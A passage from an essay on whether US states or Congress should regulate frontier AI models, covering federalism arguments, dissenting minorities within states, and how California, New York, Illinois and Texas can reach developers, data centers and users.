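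Two studies that McConnell cites describe different kinds of imitation. Craig Volden found in 2006 that states tended to copy the more successful children's health insurance programs. A legislature could judge such a program by what had happened to children in another state. William Magnuson argued in 2020 that states often "race to the middle", trying to fit in with other states. New York's amendment looks more like Magnuson's pattern, because it replaced a distinctive law with a familiar one before either had been in force long enough to judge.

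### What similar laws can teach

Repeating an experiment can be useful if each trial has different subjects, but California, New York and Illinois will mostly regulate the same companies, which can publish the same safety plan in all three states. A researcher cannot use Texas as a comparison either, because Texans use the same models. If Illinois's audit leads a developer to fix a weakness, Texans get the fix too. Three very different laws would have the same problem, because every state would experience their combined effect.

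Catastrophes are also too rare to count. Suppose the yearly chance of one is 1 percent without a law and 0.5 percent with an effective law. The chance of ten quiet years is then:

without an effective law: 0.99^10 ≈ 0.904
with an effective law: 0.995^10 ≈ 0.951

Someone who began 50 percent confident that the law worked would be only about 51 percent confident after a decade without a catastrophe. These percentages are invented, but any small probability of catastrophe leads to a similar result. Ana and Dev could therefore watch their states for ten years and resolve little of their disagreement.

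States could learn more about the intermediate steps by which a law is meant to achieve its purpose. A company that discovers a serious incident might send New York a short report within 72 hours and California a fuller one on the fifteenth day. Officials could compare the two to see what the extra time adds. But many companies will presumably send both states the same document on the same day, in which case officials will learn nothing from the different deadlines. Employees might raise more internal warnings in California, which protects them, than in New York, which does not, but the leading developers employ so many of their people in California that New York may have few cases to compare.

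Illinois has the most promising experiment. Large frontier developers will operate under its act without a required audit in 2027 and with one from 2028, so the useful comparison is between years rather than states. If auditors soon find serious departures from safety plans that companies had not disclosed, legislators elsewhere will have good evidence that self-reporting was inadequate. If auditors find nothing, the result will be harder to interpret, since the companies may have behaved well, the plans may have promised little, or the auditors may not have looked very hard. Other states can read the published summaries for free. Utah's legislators are already considering whether to require audits and how to stop companies from choosing friendly auditors, so they could use Illinois's results if they waited for them.

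### Da Silva's doubts

The strongest recent criticism of the idea that states serve as laboratories applies well beyond AI. Da Silva (2025), in *The Epistemic Case for Federalism*, examines arguments that decentralized government makes better use of knowledge, and concludes that each claimed benefit comes with significant epistemic drawbacks. Decentralization does not guarantee useful experiments and can discourage them. It can also make the people within each unit more alike, which removes some of the disagreement that was supposed to be useful. Da Silva does not deny that states sometimes learn, but he denies that this strongly supports federalism, and he expects any successful defense of federalism to rest on something else.

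A state might hold back from regulating partly because its neighbors can copy a successful experiment without bearing the expense, which gives each state an incentive to let another go first. This applies only partly to Illinois, because companies will pay most of the cost of its audits. A state that required a license to train frontier models, and lost a data center as a result, would lose much more than Illinois.

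Da Silva also asks what makes one policy better than another. A critic can judge a policy by an objective standard or by what the community wants, but the community may want both an outcome and a policy that works against it. Da Silva's example is a town that wants both economic growth and barriers to immigration, which conflict if economists are right that immigration increases growth. Ana and Dev have a related problem, because she would call L a success if no model had escaped control, while he would count the medicines that arrived late. Unless they agree in advance on what to measure, each could conclude from the same ten years that they had been right.

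Another common argument for leaving decisions to smaller units is that they have local knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003), James Madison thought the states were best placed to deal with "local circumstances and lesser interests". In Da Silva's example, the residents of a town know which back roads drivers would use to avoid a toll. Illinois has no comparable knowledge about whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. California comes closer, because many of the people who build and test these models live there, but Congress can ask them to testify. Da Silva adds that local preferences may count for little in a field as important as nuclear policy. Anyone who takes Ana's fears seriously would put frontier models in the same class.

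Part of Da Silva's critique has less force here. He defines federalism as giving each level of government the final say over some subjects, so the national government may be unable to correct a state's mistake. But Congress could override the states' frontier AI laws by statute, and to that extent the present arrangement resembles the revocable decentralization that worries him less.

Müller could reply that the states have not yet tried what he recommends. Three versions of one template are a poor test of the value of diversity. But more diversity would raise companies' compliance costs. Schruers wants one consistent national standard because companies must deal with every difference between state laws, including differences in what counts as an AI product. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told the same audience that Congress should find the strongest state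 protections and match them. His proposal would make some use of what states have done, but it would not show which protections work, because the strongest rule on paper may not be the most effective.

### The conditions for devolution

Leaving a question to the states is most useful when disagreement follows state borders, a rule's effects are mostly local, people can afford to move away, and states can compare their results. A ban on sports betting comes fairly close to meeting all four conditions. The rules that states have adopted or might adopt for frontier models meet far fewer.

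| Rule | Do majorities differ by state? | Are the effects mostly local? | Does moving help? | Can states compare results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on sports betting | Plausibly | Mostly | Yes | Fairly well |
| Published safety plan | Probably not | No | No | Hardly |
| Independent audit | Unknown | No | No | Before and after 2028, in Illinois |
| Whistleblower protection | Unknown | Partly | Yes, for employees | Only with enough cases |
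| Ban on offering large models | Unknown | No | Yes, for users | For lost uses, not for avoided catastrophes |

The second condition is the hardest to meet, and defenders of the states have long accepted it. McConnell quotes James Wilson, who told Pennsylvania's ratifying convention in 1787 that the national government should handle whatever reaches beyond one state and each state should handle what stays within it. Fiefia drew nearly the same line at the December discussion. He wanted states to keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But his bill would require safety protocols and incident reports from AI companies in Utah. He could defend the bill by saying that Congress has not acted, but that is a reason for Utah to stand in for Congress, and it would apply even if everyone in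 the country agreed about AI.

States could make their results comparable by using the same categories for incidents, deciding what auditors should count and sharing what they learn with each other, although no legislature can change where people live or where a model's effects fall. Schruers made a related point when he said lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure. Illinois's act requires auditors to describe every material deviation from a company's duties but provides no common scale for rating how serious each one is. The first audits are not due until 2028, so Illinois and any state that hopes to learn from them have about a year to agree on a scale.

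## Dissenters inside each state

State borders helped in the four-person example because Dev, who would rather have no frontier rule at all, lived in a different state from Ana and Ben. If he takes a job in their state, Ana and Ben still prefer published safety plans (T), audits (A) and licenses (L) to no rule (N), but Dev ranks all three below N. No law is then eligible on Gaus's test, because Dev's objection defeats the state's rule just as it defeated the national one.

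Moving the decision from Congress to the state still leaves Dev outvoted, now by a majority in his own state. Political philosophers call someone in his position an internal minority, or a minority within a minority, because he disagrees with most people in a state that is itself a small part of the nation.

### Groups and their own dissenters

The idea comes from debates in the 1990s about religious and cultural groups. Many liberals had come to think that a small group needs some protection from the majority around it, such as control of its own schools. In *Internal Minorities and their Rights*, Green (1995) asked what such a group owes to members who disagree with it. He thought a group that demands respect from the majority because it is small could hardly refuse the same respect to an even smaller number of people inside it. *Minorities within Minorities* (2005), a collection edited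 by Eisenberg and Spinner-Halev, examines the question through cases from South Africa, the United States, India, Canada and Britain.

One of the debate's best-known examples comes from Susan Moller Okin's *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997). In the 1980s, France quietly let immigrant men bring in more than one wife. Some of the wives later told reporters that polygamy was barely tolerable in their home countries and unbearable in France. Okin concluded that respecting a group's customs can amount to respecting the wishes of its most powerful members.

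Chandran Kukathas had taken nearly the opposite view in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992). He regarded groups as voluntary associations and held that outsiders should not impose their own standards on them as long as members were free to leave. Some groups would treat their members badly, but he was more afraid of a central authority with enough power to correct them all, because everyone would have to live with its mistakes.

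Kukathas's view supports leaving the decision to each state. Illinois could keep its audits and Indiana could do without them, and a bad decision by either would do less damage than one by Congress. Okin would ask which residents bear the burden of this arrangement. The comparison with her example has limits, because a rule about safety plans does not govern anyone's marriage or faith. If Dev only uses chatbots, the law costs him a few cents a year, but it may matter much more to him if he owns part of a developer.

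In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Will Kymlicka distinguished between external protections, which limit what the larger society can do to a group, and internal restrictions, which limit what the group's own members can do. That distinction still applies to states. Illinois seeks an external protection when it resists federal preemption, and it imposes an internal restriction when it fines a developer whose owners live in Chicago. A good argument against federal preemption therefore doesn't justify the fine.

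### The resident who wants a rule

The other kind of dissenter is someone like Ana in a state with no frontier law. Nobody fines her, so she has no complaint under the presumption of liberty, although the company next door may be exposing her to a danger she never accepted. Her position is closer to Okin's example than Dev's is, because the wives suffered mainly from the authorities' decision not to interfere.

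A dissenter who wants her state to act cannot force it to do so by suing. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), Wisconsin social workers had received repeated reports that a father was beating his young son but left the boy with him, and the father eventually caused him permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not require the county to protect the boy, because it generally does not require a state to protect people from private violence. Since the Constitution does not require a state to prevent violence that officials know about, it is very unlikely to require one to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen.

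Politically, however, Ana may be better placed than Dev. If 80 percent of American adults favor safety rules, as Gallup found, she belongs to the national majority even if her own legislature ignores her. English speakers in Quebec are similarly a minority in their province but part of the majority in Canada. *The Rights of Internal Linguistic Minorities* (2005), a chapter in the collection, discusses such groups. Ana can ask Congress for minimum federal standards, which would give her some protection wherever she lived. Dev has no national majority to appeal to, at least on whether there should be rules.

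### Madison's warning

The worry that small political units are dangerous for dissenters is much older than this literature. In *The Federalist 10*, Madison (1787) supported the proposed Constitution by arguing that a large republic would protect people from factions, which he defined as groups of citizens whose shared passion or interest sets them against other people's rights or the community's lasting interests. He thought a faction with less than half the votes could obstruct the government but would eventually lose, while a majority faction could do what it liked.

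Madison thought a majority was more likely to oppress a minority in a small society. Fewer interests compete there, so one of them more often has a majority, and its members can more easily find each other and act together. He wrote that a "rage for paper money" was less likely to take over the Union than one state, and less likely to take over a state than a county.

The four-person example shows how this could work. In a national vote between A and N, Ana and Ben vote for audits while Cleo and Dev vote against them, so the bill fails on a tie. T then beats N by three votes to one. If a state border leaves Cleo outside, A beats both N and T by two votes to one among the remaining three. Dev would have lived under T, his second choice, if the nation had decided. He gets A, his third choice, because his state's voters no longer include Cleo, who disagreed with him about T but also opposed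 audits.

Even a small state has too many people for a national minority to be likely to become a local majority by chance. Suppose 40 percent of Americans were hostile to AI companies and would support almost any burden on them. They would form a majority in about 25 percent of randomly chosen groups of 11 people, about 2 percent of groups of 101, and practically no groups of millions, the size of a state's adult population. Madison's warning therefore applies to Illinois only if an opinion or an interest is concentrated there. A state without an AI industry might burden developers because few of its voters work for them, and a state that depends on data centers might refuse to protect someone like Ana.

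A large republic also makes it harder for majorities with a good case to act. If preventing a catastrophe required audits, the tie in the national vote would be a disaster. Madison also called a majority a faction only when it acted against the rights of other citizens or the interests of the community. Legislators who make a company publish a safety plan because they fear an engineered virus are not obviously attacking anyone's rights.

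### How far down does the argument go?

If Dev's objection is a reason to take the question away from Congress, it seems to be a reason to take it away from his state too. The argument for devolution runs into a regress:

1. A unit may not impose a rule that one of its members has good reason to reject.
2. If a unit can't justify any rule, the question passes to smaller units.
3. A smaller unit may also contain someone who has good reason to reject every rule.

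Steps 1 and 2 then apply again, moving the question from the nation to the state, the city and the street. It is certain to stop only at the individual, where each person follows the rule he likes and there is no law. Robert Paul Wolff accepted something close to this conclusion in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), where he argued that only a unanimous direct democracy can have authority over people without violating their autonomy.

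Anyone who prefers states to Congress because they have fewer dissenters should, for the same reason, prefer Evanston, a Chicago suburb with roughly 60,000 adults, to Illinois. If one adult in a million shares Dev's ranking, the chance that nobody in Illinois does is only about 1 in 22,000. The chance is about 14 percent for Chicago, which has roughly 2 million adults, and 94 percent for Evanston.

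A defender of state laws therefore has to explain why Dev's veto fails at the state level. Several explanations are possible, and most would also apply to his veto in Congress.

### Leaving the state

Kukathas answered that dissenters may leave. This was controversial even for the groups he was writing about. Okin later pointed out that the girls and women who have most reason to leave a group are often the least able to, because they have had less schooling and married young. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) credits Green's 1998 article, *Rights of Exit*, with an influential critique of the idea that people can leave a culture as customers leave a shop.

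Leaving Illinois is much easier than leaving a religion, and Dev would keep his friends, language and beliefs. But an ordinary user who moves to Indiana will find the same model there, which weakens Vallier's case for exit. Engineers, founders and others with a more direct stake can gain more by moving, although a founder's company may still owe duties to the state he left.

Telling dissenters to move also raises a problem of principle. David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying where they are, comparing them to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. Moving to Indiana is much easier than that, but Hume's objection does not depend on how hard it is to leave. Telling Dev to leave if he dislikes the law assumes that Ana and Ben already have authority over the place where all three live, because without it he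 could just as well tell them to leave.

Kukathas could at least say that members join a group or choose to stay in it. *Beyond exit rights* (Weinstock, 2009), another chapter of the collection, similarly begins with the many kinds of groups people form when they are free to associate. A state differs from these groups because most people are subject to its laws without having joined it.

Even so, states do have an advantage over the nation because they are easier to leave. A person can move to another state without a visa or a new citizenship. But cities are even easier to leave, so this advantage cannot explain why states, rather than cities, should decide.

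### Accepting a procedure

People often accept a decision they dislike because they accept the way it was made. Dev might have good reason to reject T but also to accept a legislature that sometimes enacts laws like T, because he needs some way to settle disputes about roads, schools and theft.

Suppose the legislature settles 50 questions. On 35 of them Dev is better off with its decision than with no law, by 3 points each, and on the other 15 he is worse off, by 4 points each. His total is positive:

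35 × 3 − 15 × 4 = 45

Dev therefore has reason to accept the whole arrangement, including his losses. He would do even better if he were exempt from the 15 laws he dislikes, but Ana and Ben would want exemptions too, and the arrangement would collapse. But if Dev thinks a frontier law will delay medicines and lower his total by another 50 points, to −5, he has reason to want the legislature kept out of this one subject.

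Gaus also relied on a procedure. Ganghof explains that Gaus thought people could agree on abstract principles but not on how to apply them, so they needed democracy as a kind of umpire. But Gaus allowed the procedure to choose only from the eligible set. For Ana and Ben, that set contains A and L, but it is empty once Dev is included. To bind Dev, the procedure needs the wider authority that Christiano gives to majority votes, which can bind people to laws they had reason to reject.

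Ganghof warns that people who cannot agree on a policy may not agree on how to decide it either. He settles on majority rule because it treats voters equally. The result does not depend on who casts which vote, and the rule does not favor any option in advance.

By this standard, a state legislature does somewhat better than Congress. Since *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), states have had to draw districts of roughly equal population for both houses. California and Wyoming each have two US senators, although California has more than 65 times as many people. A state can therefore claim to treat its voters more equally. That advantage is limited because the Senate's 60-vote rule favors existing law, which helps people like Dev. If a frontier law passed the Senate despite that rule, he would have less reason to complain about the procedure than he has in Illinois. Otherwise, the appeal to a procedure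 works as well for Congress as for a state.

A vote in Illinois cannot settle whether the people of Illinois are the right group to vote. *A(nother) democratic case for federalism* (Da Silva, 2024) discusses this as the boundary problem. A democratic decision needs an existing group to make it, so choosing that group democratically would first require another group. A theory of who should decide must also specify which subjects a group controls, and for which people and places. The legal boundaries of Illinois provide an answer that everyone can recognize, but they do not show that it is the best one for frontier models.

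### People who always lose

The case for accepting a procedure is weakest for a persistent minority, people whom the same majority outvotes on one subject after another. Ganghof's argument for majority rule makes an exception for such structural minorities. Da Silva bases one of three democratic reasons for federalism on this problem, since people who always lose national votes could govern themselves on some subjects in a smaller unit.

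A person who loses ten votes in a row probably faces a solid bloc of opponents. If their side won 60 percent of votes and the results were independent, the chance of losing ten in a row would be 0.4^10, or about 1 in 9,500. Losing once or twice would be too common to suggest such a bloc.

Opponents of strict AI rules have not lost consistently. Newsom vetoed California's stricter bill in 2024, legislators in California and New York dropped compulsory audits, and Congress has enacted no federal rules. Dev may lose on AI in Illinois and win on taxes there next year. Ana has lost about as often as he has. Some people may belong to a persistent minority for other reasons, such as race or religion, but an opinion about frontier models does not put Dev or Ana in one.

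### Rights as a minimum

A majority can also be fair to dissenters by respecting their basic rights. Dev keeps his vote, his freedom to criticize the law and his right to a fair hearing in court. These protections rule out the worst things a state could do to him, such as jailing him for saying that AI is safe. They do not show that an audit is justified, because a law can respect all his rights and still give him good reason to reject it.

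Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, doubts that individual rights are enough to protect national minorities. For example, a government could encourage people from the majority to settle in a minority's region until they outnumbered the original inhabitants, or take powers away from the region's government. It could do either without violating anyone's freedom of speech or right to vote. People who share an opinion about AI are not a national minority in Kymlicka's sense, but his argument shows why individual rights are a poor guide to who should decide. Dev's individual rights can stay the same whether Congress, Illinois or Chicago regulates frontier models.

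The minimum is also better for Dev than for Ana. He has some constitutional arguments against a frontier law, including the one about compelled speech, while she has almost none in favor of one after *DeShaney*. Since most of the Bill of Rights binds both Congress and the states, a national rule could pass this test as easily as a state's.

### The best-supported rule

Perhaps a law only has to be better justified than the alternatives, even if not everyone accepts it. One simple way to compare the options is the Borda count, which gives three points to each person's first choice, two to the second, one to the third and none to the last.

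| | Ana | Ben | Dev | Total in their state | Cleo | National total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (N) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Safety plans (T) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Plans and audits (A) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Licenses (L) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In the state where Ana, Ben and Dev live, audits have the most support and having no rule has the least. Dev's veto would therefore leave the state with its least-supported option, which is a serious problem for the unanimity test. Nationally, safety plans have the most support. If having the most support is enough to justify a law, the state may require audits, but Congress may also require safety plans.

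Gaus would object that the count replaces a justification to each person with a total, and that Dev is still owed a reason of his own. The points also ignore how much each step matters to a person. Ana gets one point for the step from N to T, which she may think would save her life, and Ben gets one point for the step from T to A, which may matter to him only slightly. A defender could compare the quality of the reasons instead of counting people, but that would reopen the argument about how dangerous frontier models are.

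### Do companies count?

Frontier laws mostly bind a few corporations, but on Gaus's theory those companies are not themselves a dissenting minority, because only people belong to the public. A company has no veto beyond those of its founders, shareholders and employees. It does have rights in court, including some protection for its speech.

The literature on internal minorities gives companies even less support. Green and Okin worried about people who depend on a group for much of their lives and have little power in it. A company with revenue above $500 million can hire lobbyists, sue and move its offices. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that two large developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the Illinois law. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments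 without national standards. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

Madison would have taken the owners more seriously. He considered the unequal distribution of property the most common source of faction, and he feared that majorities would cancel debts or overtax the rich. He wrote that every shilling a majority loads onto the minority in taxes is "a shilling saved to their own pockets". Illinois's act slightly resembles his example. It makes large frontier developers pay the whole cost of administering it, including any deficit from earlier years, although it is meant to protect everybody. Penalties go into a fund of the attorney general, who alone can sue for the large ones. These provisions would worry Madison less because the fees can pay only for administering the act, not for other things such as schools, and because the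 attorney general must ask a court for the large penalties rather than set them. Many regulators also charge the businesses they supervise. The state emergency agency can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day without a lawsuit, but only for a missing or false disclosure statement and only after a hearing.

Companies also have dissenters. An engineer who thinks her employer is hiding a danger is in the minority there, and leaving may end her chance to correct the problem. Illinois protects such employees from the more powerful company by requiring large developers to send quarterly reports on anonymous warnings from safety employees to all officers and directors except any whom a warning accuses.

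### Illinois and its cities

Illinois officials justified the state's law partly by the federal government's failure to pass one. According to Dougherty, Governor Pritzker said when he signed it that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", and the bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said that Illinois was "not willing to wait". But Section 35 of the same law stops Illinois's cities from acting on their own by making the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State".

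The section limits home rule, the power the Illinois constitution gives larger cities, and smaller ones that vote for it, to run their own affairs without the legislature's permission. It covers only frontier models, so Chicago could still regulate how landlords use AI to choose tenants, although Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the act describes the section as a ban on local regulation of AI in general. An earlier version contained a sentence that would also have barred home-rule cities from regulating disclosures about the use of AI in commercial communications with consumers. Edly-Allen filed an amendment to delete that sentence on May 20, 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, 2026), and the final act does not contain it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, California's law also displaces local rules, while New York's does not mention them.

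There is nothing legally odd about this. Congress did not create Illinois and cannot abolish it, whereas the Supreme Court held in *Hunter v. Pittsburgh* (1907) that a state may enlarge, shrink or abolish its cities as it sees fit. There are also practical reasons for it, since Illinois has more than 200 home-rule governments, few if any of which employ someone who can evaluate a frontier model, and a developer could not reasonably follow 200 different rules for one product.

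But Congress could give much the same reasons for displacing the laws of 50 states. Whether Illinois is being inconsistent depends on why it claims the right to act. If it claims that right because smaller jurisdictions have fewer dissenters or know their residents better, Chicago has a stronger claim than Illinois, and a town full of people like Dev should be free to opt out. Madison's argument for favoring Illinois over Chicago also favors Congress over Illinois.

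Illinois can defend its ban on local AI rules more easily if it argues only that someone has to act and Congress has not. On that argument, Chicago has no need to act once the legislature has passed a statewide law. But the ban takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state's own requirements for safety plans and audits do not begin until 2028. The defense is therefore weaker for 2027, when Illinois does not require a safety plan and bars Chicago from requiring one.

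The gap-filling defense also implies that Illinois should give way if Congress fills the gap. The act gives way only to a federal standard that requires comparable audits. If Congress required safety plans without audits and left state laws in place, Illinois would keep requiring audits because it considered the federal rule too weak. Chicago, however, is not allowed to require a license on the grounds that it considers the state's audits too weak.

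## Where developers, data centers and users are, and what each state can reach

No single state contains the whole frontier AI industry. Most of the leading developers have their head offices in California, but their largest data centers are in other states and their customers are everywhere. A state's power over a developer therefore depends on its nexus with the company, meaning the connection (such as a head office, hardware, sales or users) that lets the state apply its law to the company.

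### The industry by state

OpenAI and Anthropic have their head offices in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested, describes California as "home to many of the leading AI companies". The main exception is Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI, whose parent company, SpaceX, is in Starbase, Texas (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). There is no official list of large frontier developers yet, but Illinois's emergency agency must publish the names of those that register with it from January 2027.

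Most of the hardware is elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, gives the figures below for the five largest data centers. The power figures include computing equipment but not cooling. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

| Data center | State | Power (megawatts) | Owner | Developers using it | Their head offices |
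|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 1,246 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | Texas, California |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,037 | Amazon | Anthropic | California |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | 824 | Oracle | OpenAI | California |
| Prometheus | Ohio | 676 | Meta | Meta | California |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | 636 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | California, Washington |

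None of these developers has its head office in the same state as the data center it uses. The order of the top two data centers is uncertain. Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first on November 6 in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), when the estimate for Colossus 2 was still 946 megawatts. Epoch AI also warns that about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

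Epoch tracks 99 AI data centers worldwide. Texas has 15, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Iowa and Nebraska have four each. California, New York and Illinois also have AI data centers but are not among the top five states. Upsite's *The Changing Face of US Data Center Distribution* includes an older count of eight AI chip clusters in California and 17 in Texas. New York has Lake Mariner, a site near Lake Ontario that Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) raised the site's estimated capacity from 42 to 210 megawatts on October 31. Epoch expects the largest site in 2028 to be in Wisconsin and the third largest in New Mexico, neither of which is in the current top five.

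Users are harder to count, but Anthropic has published figures by state for its model Claude. According to Axios' *California is among the top states for AI use* (2025), California accounted for about 25 percent of American use in 2025, or 2.13 times its share of the working-age population. Anthropic reported even higher use per person in Washington, D.C. (3.82 times its population share) and Utah (3.78 times). The differences between states are shrinking. The top five states' share of per-person use fell from 30 percent in August 2025 to 24 percent in February 2026, according to Doig's *How AI is Reshaping the Economy*, which summarizes a later Anthropic report. If use per person were equal everywhere, five states' share would be about 10 percent.

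A state's power over sales depends on how much a company would lose by leaving the state. If Illinois's share of Claude use matches its 4 percent share of the US population, Anthropic would lose about six times as many users by leaving California as by leaving Illinois.

### One model in many states

Suppose a company with its head office and staff in San Francisco rents a data center in Indiana and trains a model there. It then copies the weights to data centers in Texas, Georgia and New York, and sells access in all fifty states.

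Indiana's power comes from hosting the data center, which needs land, electricity, water and usually a permit for its generators' exhaust. State or local officials can refuse any of these. Local governments often control land use. Virginia's Loudoun County, for example, voted in September 2026 to pause new data center applications, according to a headline published with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

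But Indiana officials may deal only with the building's owner, and an electricity meter reveals little about the tenant's work. New Carlisle's chips have the computing power of about 818,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip that performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. If they run at 40 percent of full speed, the time needed to reach the legal threshold for a frontier model is:

10^26 ÷ (818,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 306,000 seconds, or about three and a half days

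The site could therefore train several frontier models in a month, or none. A utility might recognize training from sudden swings in demand, but it couldn't tell what the model could do. Cutting the power would affect every tenant, so at Colossus 2 a shutoff aimed at SpaceXAI would also stop Anthropic's work.

California can directly regulate a developer based there. The company's managers, records and safety staff are in the state, so officials know whom to question and courts can easily enforce orders. Sometimes the state can demand more than its frontier AI law does. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring after it accepted conditions that included a safety committee able to halt a model's release. They had this leverage, which they lack over Google and Meta, because a nonprofit controlled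 OpenAI and both states supervise charities.

Once training ends, a model's weights are a file. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The company can copy the file to another state in under half an hour over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Georgia could require the company to guard the copy in Georgia against theft, and a judge there might order the company to hand it over, but neither measure would affect the copies it keeps in Texas and New York.

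Every state has some control at the point of sale, because it can forbid the company to offer the model to residents or allow sales only on conditions. The company can identify customers in the state by their billing and internet addresses, although a determined user can disguise her location. A ban on *using* the model would work against hospitals and banks, which could lose their licenses for violating it, but would hardly affect people using the model at home.

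After harm occurs, the state and the victims can sue even without a frontier AI law. A court must have authority over the company, but ordinary business in the state is often enough. In *Ford v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court let Montana's courts hear a suit over a fatal crash there, even though Ford had first sold the car in another state, because Ford sold and serviced the same model throughout Montana. A lawsuit comes too late for people who have died, but the prospect of one can make companies more careful, unless the damage would be more than the company could ever pay.

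### The Texas pause

Texas is the clearest recent example of control through infrastructure. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott (2026) ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the grid. The order barred the state's utility commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, from approving more data centers until the audit was complete. ERCOT was considering requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the record demand on its grid, and about 90 percent of the new requests came from data centers.

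The same day, ERCOT stopped its first group study of large power users and stopped letting data centers of 75 megawatts or more switch on, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. On September 21, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centers. The Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center construction pause will take ‘several months’* reported that 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centers, were waiting for the audit.

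Companies will build less than the total of 474 gigawatts, since developers often file requests for projects that never happen. In September, ERCOT gave 204 projects, totaling 66.4 gigawatts, its highest priority and excluded 373 others, totaling 302.2 gigawatts, from the first study. Even so, no state frontier law lets an official delay so much computing capacity, let alone within a day.

The pause had nothing to do with the safety of AI models. In his letter, Abbott asked about each project's ownership, public subsidies, electricity, water and cooling, and about noise and other effects on neighbors. California's expert report on frontier policy, by Bommasani and colleagues, covers AI models but expressly leaves out the environmental effects of data centers.

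A state could use its data center rules to regulate frontier models. Texas already makes companies disclose their owners before they can connect to the grid, so it could also make them disclose every training run above 10^26 operations. Its current threshold would be too high for that purpose. A 75-megawatt facility might have 60 megawatts left for computing after cooling, enough for roughly 60,000 H100s or equivalent chips. At 40 percent of full speed, these could reach 10^26 operations in about 48 days. A company could therefore train a frontier model in a data center just small enough to be exempt from the pause.

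The order also had less effect on projects already under way. Bavto (2026), in *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT*, notes that it did not automatically affect existing sites and that the parts of Texas outside ERCOT follow a different process. Epoch estimates that Stargate Abilene grew from 618 to 824 megawatts on November 1, presumably with earlier approvals or its own generators. In October, environmental groups noticed that the environmental agency was still approving some construction permits for data centers, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a reprint of a Texas Tribune story. The agency then shut down its automated filing system and required applicants to file on paper.

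The agency was issuing permits again by November 16. As of November 28, there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended, and ERCOT's findings were due on December 10. Abbott had by then lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January 2027 and has promised to pause data center approvals until the legislature passes stricter rules.

Other states might find it harder to copy Texas. ERCOT's grid lies entirely within Texas and has only limited links to the rest of the country, so federal regulators have little authority over it. Ohio and Indiana belong to regional grids that cross state lines, where federal regulators have more authority. Both states could still refuse construction permits, and their local governments could refuse land.

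### How each frontier law defines its reach

The three frontier laws mostly ignore buildings and regulate companies, but they differ in the connection they require.

California's statute does not require a frontier developer to have trained its model in the state. Its text in AGORA defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The $500 million revenue threshold counts all of a company's revenue, so a company could exceed it without earning anything in California.

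New York's law is narrower. As MultiState quotes it, the act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". Because of the words "in part", the act could cover a model if one engineer helped to train it from an office in Manhattan, or if a few weeks of the computing took place at Lake Mariner. A model that runs at Lake Mariner operates in New York even if all of its users live in Ohio.

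In the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the state's registration rule applies to companies that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State", but the sections on safety plans, audits and incident reports do not mention a place. A company in Texas might therefore have to undergo an audit under Illinois law even if it did not have to register there.

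Here is how the clauses would apply to a large frontier developer based in Texas:

| What the company does | California | New York | Illinois registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells access in every state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trains in Tennessee and uses the model only inside its Texas offices | Yes on the wording, but a court might disagree | Probably not | Probably not |
| Does the same, but runs part of the training in New York | Yes on the wording, but a court might disagree | Yes | Probably not |
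| Gives the weights away online | Yes on the wording | Probably | Probably |

California's reach is in doubt because its courts presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. In practice, a company that wants American customers will fall under all three laws, so the differences matter mainly for models that a developer does not release. New York's clause seems to exclude such a model if all of the work takes place outside New York, even if the developer sells other models to New Yorkers.

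### Moving and splitting the training

A company can avoid a state's control over land and electricity by training somewhere else. During a long training run, engineers regularly save the model's weights and the other data they need to resume. They can send these files to another state within hours and continue training there if enough chips are available.

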